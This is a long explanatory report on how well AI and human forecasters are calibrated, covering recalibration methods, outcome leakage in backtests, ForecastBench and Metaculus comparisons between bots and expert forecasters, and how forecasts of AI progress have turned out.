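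Platt scaling also helped bots in Metaculus tournaments. Using forecasts from the first two tournaments of 2025, Metaculus found that it improved Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. These gains could mean the bots were either too cautious or too confident, because the same formula corrects both.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2025 test by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, and mostly did worse than the base rate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tried the 1.73 multiplier on a different set of questions, and the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The multiplier also made the forecasts less consistent. The squared error rose by 61% on a test of whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

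One reason for the conflict is that the same model can err in different directions on different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that its model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of statistical series. The paper therefore tested Platt scaling with a separate $b$ for each source. Changing $b$ could correct forecasts that were too high or too low on one source, but because the multiplier was the same for all sources, the method couldn't make forecasts more confident on one source and less confident on another.

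A second explanation is that averaging overconfident forecasts can produce one that is too cautious. Suppose the two forecasters with separate clues each say 80% when their own clue justifies only 70%, so both are overconfident. When they agree, their average is 80%, but the event happens 84% of the time, so the average is too cautious. A test of single answers can therefore find overconfidence while a test of averages finds excessive caution, and both can be correct.

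Extremizing by default would be risky for a bot maker. In the spring 2026 tournament, bots that extremized tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30, according to Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*. The correlation could be due to chance, especially since Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots at once.

Correcting only one side's forecasts can also change which side scores better. Metaculus describes a system by Phan and colleagues that had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 questions, slightly worse than a human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, which beat the crowd's, but the crowd's forecasts were not corrected in the same way.

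### Capping extreme forecasts

Some bot makers limit how extreme a forecast can be, for example by raising anything below 2% to 2% and lowering anything above 98% to 98%. This protects against blunders rather than ordinary miscalibration. A bot may misread the question, rely on old news or treat an open question as settled, and then give a nearly certain forecast that is wrong.

Under a log score, a cap that raises a bot's forecast from 0.1% to 2% reduces the penalty by 3.0 if the event happens and increases it by 0.019 if it doesn't. One such reduction therefore offsets the increases from more than 150 questions where the event doesn't happen. But if events the bot puts at 0.1% happen less often than about once in 150 questions, the bot would score better without the cap. Its capped forecasts will also be miscalibrated whenever the true chance is below 2%.

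Tournament results don't settle whether capping helps. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covered 39 bot makers, 29 of them prize winners, after the fall 2025 tournament. Among the winners, Metaculus found a correlation of 0.48 between capping and score. In the spring 2026 survey, the correlation among 41 bots was −0.03. The later bots may have made fewer blunders, or the first result may have been luck.

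### Reading confidence from inside the model

Platt scaling uses only a model's stated probability. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for better information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the model's answer is right.

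The main test used an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. It answered each question with a name or short phrase instead of a yes or no, and gave a confidence level for each answer. The model was overconfident, with answers given about 93% confidence right 70% of the time and those given 75% right 44% of the time. Across 3,020 answers to 302 questions, the expected calibration error was 0.093 for the model's stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

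The probe was no better than the stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the whole gain was in calibration. Sarfati and colleagues compared the probe with the uncorrected stated confidence, and applying Platt scaling to that confidence might have worked as well. In a separate test on maths problems, they did recalibrate the stated confidence of a model trained to give good confidence estimates. The recalibrated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143.

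Probes look more promising for models with no special training in forecasting. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's ECE was 0.102, compared with 0.255 for the model's stated confidence. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the probe assigned more confidence to the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated confidence. Only rescaling the stated confidence could not improve how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

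### When past errors are a poor guide

A correction fitted on past questions works only if the forecaster makes similar errors on future ones. For example, the probe in the main test was less well calibrated on questions from a news source it hadn't been trained on, where its ECE was 0.140. That was still better than the stated confidence, which had an ECE of 0.178.

Platt scaling has the same weakness. When Alur and colleagues fitted it on other ForecastBench questions, it improved the Brier score by 0.0069, but when they fitted it on a different collection of questions, it improved the score by only 0.0036. The gain from isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any rising curve, fell from 0.0043 to 0.0006, probably because it had learned quirks of the other collection that didn't apply to ForecastBench.

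Testing a correction on later events is stricter still. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) studied prediction markets on whether people would achieve their own goals, and found that the markets tended to be too optimistic. A correction fitted on markets that closed before 2025 lowered the Brier score on later ones by only 1.5%, which could easily be chance. Correcting even a consistent bias may improve forecasts very little if the bias is small compared with the unpredictability of the events.

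When a weather service changes models, it can run the new one on old dates, as the European Centre did for 1982 to 2001. A language model's training data may include what happened on those dates, so a new model starts with at most a few months of usable questions. That may be enough to fit a single multiplier to correct its forecasts, but it is unlikely to show whether its 2% forecasts should be 1% or 4%.

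## How language-model forecasters do on live questions

A live question is one whose outcome nobody knows when the forecaster answers it. Most language-model results so far come from backtests, in which researchers ask a model old questions and try to keep it from learning the outcomes. Backtests are quick, and researchers can repeat them with every new model. But information about the outcome often leaks through, which makes the model look better than it is.

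In several backtests, language models have matched superforecasters. On past ForecastBench questions, for example, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Metaculus did not accept such results as proof in its May review, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), because of possible leakage and small samples.

### How answers leak into backtests

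A question that already has an answer can reveal it, as in the earlier example about whether a minister would resign by December. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that, for this reason, at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another needed no forecasting.

Writing questions from later news reports causes a different problem, because the events can be too specific for anyone to have asked about in advance. One published question is whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Even weak classifiers correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same set by exploiting shortcuts in how the questions were written.

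Web searches can leak far more. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched Google for pages dated before each question opened. A language model then checked about 100 pages per question for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page pointed strongly to the answer, and for 41%, a page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

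The date filters fail because web pages change. A search about North Korean missile tests returned a 2016 article with news of a December 2023 launch beside it. Another page, marked as last updated in 2020, mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer, as when a timeline of US-Iran conflict runs to 2025 and includes no war.

El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions whose answers had appeared in Google search results. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it saw only pages without leaks, about the same as with no pages at all, and 0.108 when it saw the pages that pointed strongly to the answer. The whole apparent benefit of searching therefore came from leakage. The average effect over all questions would be smaller, since these were the worst cases.

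Additional filters help. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also blocks the websites that settle each question and cuts off its other data tools at the forecast date. But filters can't make a search engine rank old pages as it would have at the time. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

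The model's training data can leak outcomes too. Developers publish a cutoff date for this data, and the usual check is whether the model does better on events before that date than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check doesn't work. They tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of them could have memorised an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the older half of their questions. A model's knowledge is more current just after its training data ends than a year later, so its forecasts can get worse over time even without leakage.

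Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate the two. A sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff is one example of evidence that can. Using methods of this kind, they found no significant leakage in five models that had done better on older questions.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. In Zhang and Stadie's model, leakage pulls the honest forecast $h$ part of the way towards the outcome $y$:

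$$p = (1-w)\,h + w\,y$$

If a leak moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome, the remaining error is $1-w$ times the original, and the squared error is $(1-w)^2$ times the original. A leak that moves the forecast halfway therefore improves the Brier score by 75%.

Such a leak also distorts calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives a 30% chance to each of a group of events, and leakage pulls each forecast halfway to the outcome. The model then gives 65% to every event that happened and 15% to every event that didn't, so it looks badly underconfident. Platt scaling fitted to this backtest would make the model's live forecasts too extreme. Leakage can also make an overconfident model look calibrated.

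Live questions avoid these problems, but researchers have to wait for the answers and usually end up with far fewer of them.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which releases a new set of questions every two weeks. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of question. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates dataset questions from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Each dataset question can require up to eight forecasts, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

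The human standard comes from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters worked on 200 questions and clearly beat every language model at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put their Brier score at 0.081 in October 2025, compared with 0.101 for the best model.

Newer models answer different questions from the superforecasters, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

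$$d = (p-y)^2 - (m-y)^2$$

Here $m$ is the market price on the day forecasts are due, read as a probability. A negative average means the forecaster beat the market. ForecastBench then converts the result to a Brier Index. According to Epoch AI, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In preliminary rankings on dataset questions alone, 17 newer entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

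If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The data are compatible with equal skill but don't rule out a real difference, especially for xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

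### The dispute over parity

Eight days later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with human performance measured two years earlier. The institute had acknowledged that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Searches in early December found no results from that round. On November 19, Alexander (2026) still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* when he wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

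Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Teams did score better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project, so working alone probably held the superforecasters back. But ForecastBench uses the median of several superforecasters, which removes some of their individual errors. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post thought it unfair to compare that median with a single model's forecast. The complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines models.

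A third objection is that the systems may just be copying the market. ForecastBench includes a recent market price with each market question. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and the model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some explained their forecasts as adjustments to the price.

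*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, looked at how much forecasters improve on the market price. ForecastBench gives its own baseline models, which have no access to news, the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5, barely better than guessing. With the price it was 68.1, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both improved on the price.

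Dominus then tested each of 527 entries against the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two entries were significantly better, which is about the number Dominus estimates would pass by chance.

Those two were Cassi's system, whose squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's on average (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters, whose squared error was 0.017 lower (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these p-values don't need the correction, because other people had singled out both entries before the test. The argument is good in the case of the superforecasters, who had been ForecastBench's human standard since 2024, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had done well on much the same questions.

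The result is also less damning than Dominus makes it sound. The post says that no entry demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the test used the price on the due date, ten days later. That newer price is harder to beat, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than a forecaster who copied the older price would have, though some of them will have been lucky. The newer price is still a sensible standard, because a system that can search the web may find it.

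Nobody should expect a large lead over a good market. By Murphy's formula, a forecaster's lead is

$$B_m - B_f = (\text{RES}_f - \text{RES}_m) - (\text{REL}_f - \text{REL}_m)$$

where $f$ is the forecaster, $m$ is the market, RES is resolution and REL is the reliability term. A busy market is usually close to calibrated, so the forecaster can gain little from better calibration and has to know something that the traders don't. *Foresight Arena* (2026) puts the likely lead at 0.01 to 0.03, and both Cassi's system and the superforecasters fall within that range. Half of ForecastBench's market questions also have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little to improve.

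Good Judgment cites another test, a Financial Times comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. The AI relied heavily on market-based estimates and matched the market, and the superforecasters beat both. But the comparison was a backtest starting in November 2024, and the Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so it covered little more than a dozen decisions.

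### Ten bots against ten Pros

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a programme that ranks language models and runs tournaments for bots. Metaculus compares the bots with Pro forecasters who answer some of the same live questions, which addresses the complaint about an old human baseline.

The spring 2026 tournament, which Metaculus used to test team sizes, had 297 scored questions. Of the 99 that the Pros also answered, 63 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. There were also 27 that called for a numerical forecast, such as the average price of gasoline in April, and nine that were multiple-choice. The main comparison is between the Pros and a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions.

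The head-to-head score is again 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros', so a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots say 60% and the Pros say 75%, the bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it doesn't.

The Pros had better forecasting conditions than the superforecasters had on ForecastBench. They had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half of those three days and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

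| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the last score, which implies the approximate interval in the table.

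In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros did. By spring 2026, the gap was about 1%, and the change from spring to summer was too small to be meaningful. The bots did not clearly improve over the first four tournaments, so nearly all the gain came between mid-2025 and early 2026. Better models probably account for much of that gain. The top ten outside bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model.

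In a July post, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' earlier finding that Pros led in every tournament by a large margin. That finding was out of date by September 2, when Wilson (2026) published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

The best people still had an edge over the best single bots. In Metaculus's individual rankings, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville (2026) reports this in *Tetlock Among the Machines* but compares such contests to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters.

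In spring, the bots outscored the Pros by 3.5 points on numerical questions but trailed them by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 points on multiple-choice questions. These differences are based on few questions. Metaculus' system also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost all of their probability outside the allowed range, which protects bots from the penalty for their worst mistakes.

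ForecastBench has many questions, but its human baseline is old. FutureEval has a current human baseline but only about a hundred shared questions per tournament, all of which resolve within a few months. Both show that the best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people on short-term questions.

### Calibration behind the scores

Forecasters with the same accuracy can differ in calibration. Forecaster C said 5% on days when it rained 20% of the time and 95% on days when it rained 80% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.1825. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who could only separate days with a 24% chance of rain from days with a 76% chance would score almost the same. A bot that matches the superforecasters' score might therefore be better than they are at separating likely events from unlikely ones but give overconfident probabilities, or be worse at separating them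 but better calibrated.

A search found no reliability diagrams or ECEs for ForecastBench's current entrants or FutureEval's 2026 bot teams. ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and their outcomes, and some AI entries have about 3,000 resolved market questions, so anyone could draw diagrams for those entries. The superforecasters are harder to assess because only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Splitting these into ten equal bins would leave about six questions in each, and the observed frequency in a calibrated forecaster's 50% bin would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

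The best published figures for live questions come from Prophet Arena, which takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models the same news and market prices for each event. It left out forecasts made within three hours of the outcome, when access to the latest news matters more than judgment. The table gives results for five of the models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025.

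| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

The three strongest models were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between forecast probabilities and how often the events happened) of about four percentage points. All five models had a lower ECE than the market, although GPT-5 and the market were about equally accurate. Llama 4 Scout was slightly better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash but clearly less accurate.

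Differences in calibration explain little of the gap in accuracy. Being four percentage points off on every forecast adds less than 0.002 to a Brier score, and being six points off adds less than 0.004. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.035 better than Llama 4 Scout's, so unless Llama 4 Scout made a few very large calibration errors, most of that gap must come from resolution.

Good calibration didn't make the models' forecasts profitable to bet on either. Yang and colleagues calculated the return from betting a dollar on each question according to each model's forecasts. GPT-5 had the highest return of the five models, but it would have returned only 94 cents per dollar. Betting on a model's forecasts can make money only if they contain information that the market price doesn't already reflect.

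The reliability diagrams show that the best calibrated of the 23 models, OpenAI's o3, and the worst calibrated had similar errors in the middle of the scale. At the extremes, o3 was much better, and its forecasts below 10% and above 90% almost always proved right. People in IARPA's tournament, by contrast, were worst calibrated at the extremes.

Prophet Arena's results are limited evidence about forecasting in general. Sport made up 76% of the events, though the patterns held when Yang and colleagues gave the other subjects more weight. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no questions, but many depended on the same result, such as which team would win a championship. With 1,367 independent forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of nearly 0.03 by chance, so the differences among the top three are too small to rank them. The models are also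 more than a year old, and searches found no later figures.

Prophet Arena's models may have owed much of their calibration to the prices and news they saw. The five models in Nel's Kalshi test, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025), were overconfident. Only one beat the base rate, which suggests that they had much less information than Prophet Arena's models. Their accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, but the highest calibration error was about three times the lowest.

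More reasoning made calibration worse in that test, for example in GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting. On FutureEval's live questions, extra reasoning improved the scores of all eight models Metaculus tried it on, including GPT-5.2. Both results can be right if reasoning improves a model's resolution by more than it harms its calibration. They also come from different questions and settings, so they may not conflict.

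FutureEval offers only indirect evidence about calibration. Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of bots from early 2025 by an average of 0.016. Being about 13 percentage points off on every forecast would add the same amount to a Brier score, so the average bot was then much worse calibrated than Prophet Arena's best models. However, the average included many weak bots.

The scores from spring 2026 suggest the best bots have improved. In earlier tournaments, the bot team had somewhat more large losses than large wins against the Pros. Under a log score, large losses usually come from giving a low probability to something that happens. In spring, that imbalance almost disappeared. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This would happen if the Pros gave more extreme probabilities, gaining a little on most questions and losing more on surprising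 outcomes. With only 99 questions, we can't tell whether the Pros were too confident or the bots too cautious.

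## How human forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics and economics, most of which resolved within months. Crowds can be calibrated on a wider range of subjects. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved prediction-market contracts in twelve subject areas and found that events happened about as often as the market prices implied. The record on AI is much shorter. Many AI questions require forecasters to predict a number or a date, such as the best score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) by the end of a given year.

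Forecasters answer numerical questions about AI progress with a range of values and a probability for each part of the range. Their calibration can be checked by finding the percentile of each forecast where the true value landed. If a forecaster is calibrated, a tenth of the true values fall below the 10th percentile, a tenth fall above the 90th, and the rest spread evenly in between. If the forecaster is biased towards slow progress, too many land near the top. If the ranges are too narrow, too many land at both ends. Shifting the forecasts corrects bias and widening them corrects narrow ranges, but a handful of questions can rarely show which correction is needed.

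### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

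By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to each of four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score achieved on MATH (contest maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
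| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures are best read as the chance of scoring at least that well, since a score can take many values. On that reading, the actual scores fell at roughly the 91st, 93rd, 80th and 98th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts. All four are high, which looks like a bias toward underestimating scores. Narrow forecast ranges may have contributed, since wider ones would have given these results more probability.

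Fisher's method gives a rough idea of how surprising the four results are together. If $p_i$ is the probability a group gave to a result at least as good as the one that happened, then for a calibrated group and $k$ independent questions,

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. The superforecasters' value is 20.8, which a calibrated group would reach less than 1% of the time. The experts' value is 12.4, which a calibrated group would reach about 13% of the time. So the experts may just have been unlucky, while the superforecasters would need a lot of bad luck.

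But the four questions aren't independent, because better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks and then reached gold level at the olympiad. If the results count as one surprise, the superforecasters gave about a one-in-ten chance to something that happened, which calibrated forecasters do fairly often. The results probably count as somewhere between one surprise and four, and closer to one.

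The superforecasters were too optimistic on the climate questions, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The experts' better AI forecasts are therefore weaker evidence that they understood AI better.

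Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

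The resolved questions also covered events two or three years away, further ahead than most questions in IARPA's tournament. Some of the superforecasters' trouble may therefore come from the longer time horizon rather than from the subject being AI.

### An earlier contest on the same benchmarks

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had already found that forecasts of AI progress were too low. In 2021, he commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025 (*AI forecasting two years in*).

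*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that progress on benchmarks such as MATH was far in the upper tail of what AI experts and superforecasters expected. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind were the furthest off. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters again underestimated progress. The best calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also reports that both groups underestimated progress, but it finds that experts did so more than forecasters.

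The superforecasters' second miss is more worrying than their first because they had already seen one set of results. But it adds less to the evidence from the persuasion tournament than it seems to. The two contests share two benchmarks and cover some of the same years, which means much of the second miss is the same surprise counted again.

A forecast on these benchmarks can look very accurate if it is made late enough. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the middle half of the crowd's final forecast for one date ran from 85.6% to 87.9%, and the answer was 86.4%. The best score can only go up, and such a narrow range suggests that a model had already scored about that high when the crowd last updated.

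### No overall bias on Metaculus

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from Metaculus, with prize money. They covered computing hardware, the number of papers in various research fields, and economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices, as well as benchmark scores. By June 2023, 69 had resolved.

When Open Philanthropy pooled the crowd's forecasts on four subjects, the true values were spread across the forecast percentiles about as evenly as good calibration requires. But when the subjects were separated, the crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing and papers. It also overestimated the economic indicators slightly, but by no more than chance would explain.

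The pooled Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a weak check on calibration. It finds the largest gap between the share of true values that fell below a given forecast percentile and the share that should have. With 69 independent questions, the test rejects calibration at the usual 5% level only if that gap reaches about 16 percentage points.

Another Open Philanthropy finding suggests a gap of nearly that size. When the crowd expected too much progress, the true value was more likely to be below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated crowd, it would be below the 10th percentile in only a fifth of these cases. If about half of all the true values were below the crowd's median, then at least a quarter were below the 10th percentile, compared with a tenth for a calibrated crowd. The crowd's ranges were probably too narrow on the low side, even though the test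 detected no overall bias.

The crowd's accuracy was also poor. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, where zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread, which may not be a bad result. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because the less likely totals, 2 to 4 and 10 to 12, come up a third of the time.

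Many of the questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual for Metaculus and should make them harder. But scores were no worse on questions with a longer wait, so the delay may not explain the scores. Open Philanthropy also doubts that every question measures AI progress. Some were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Paper counts in neighbouring fields also tend to rise and fall together, so each of the four subjects may have provided only a few independent tests.

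Metaculus analyzed a larger set of 152 of its own AI questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts and found that it would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore consistent with perfect calibration but doesn't establish it.

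The 88 numerical questions in that set give more reason to suspect that forecasters' ranges were too narrow. Metaculus' own combined forecast weights people by their record and then extremizes the result, which makes it more confident. It beat the plain crowd on yes-or-no questions, with a score of 0.182, but did slightly worse than the crowd on numerical ones. A Metaculus researcher said that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and that extremizing increased the overconfidence.

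Forecasts from a smaller tournament in 2019 and 2020, with top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, may have erred the other way, by being too cautious. On the 23 yes-or-no questions that resolved, multiplying the forecasts' log odds by about 2.1 would have fitted the outcomes best, but the uncertainty range includes 1, which means no correction.

### Forecasts for 2025

In a more recent test, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 did. They already expected AI to move fast, and half expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. A few had strong forecasting records, but the survey didn't select for them. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened and checked the ranges that people were 80% sure contained the answer.

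| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
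| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts show no strong bias toward high or low scores. The forecast for Cybench was clearly too low and the one for OSWorld somewhat too low, while the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the actual score was 66.3%, but later raised that score to 72.6%.

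About 702 of the 906 ranges in the table, or 77%, contained the answer. That is close to the 80% respondents were aiming for, so the ranges weren't too narrow overall. But only about two in five respondents gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones. The 906 ranges also cover only seven outcomes, so many of them were right or wrong together. If revenue had only tripled, for example, many more of the revenue ranges would have contained the answer.

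Forecasts were furthest off on revenue, partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for those medians is 0.26, a little worse than saying 50% each time, but three decisions by one company provide almost no evidence about calibration.

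People who expected powerful AI soon were no better at these questions. Those who expected it by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Even the 2030 group underestimated revenue by half, and they overestimated how much the public would worry.

### The expert panel so far

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The institute doesn't appear to have scored the panel's forecasts yet, but some of them can already be compared with what happened.

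One question is about how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before an AI model's success rate drops below 80%, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because the question is about the longest time achieved, the answer can't be lower than that. The public's median was therefore too low, and the other two could still be exceeded in the more than seven months left in the year.

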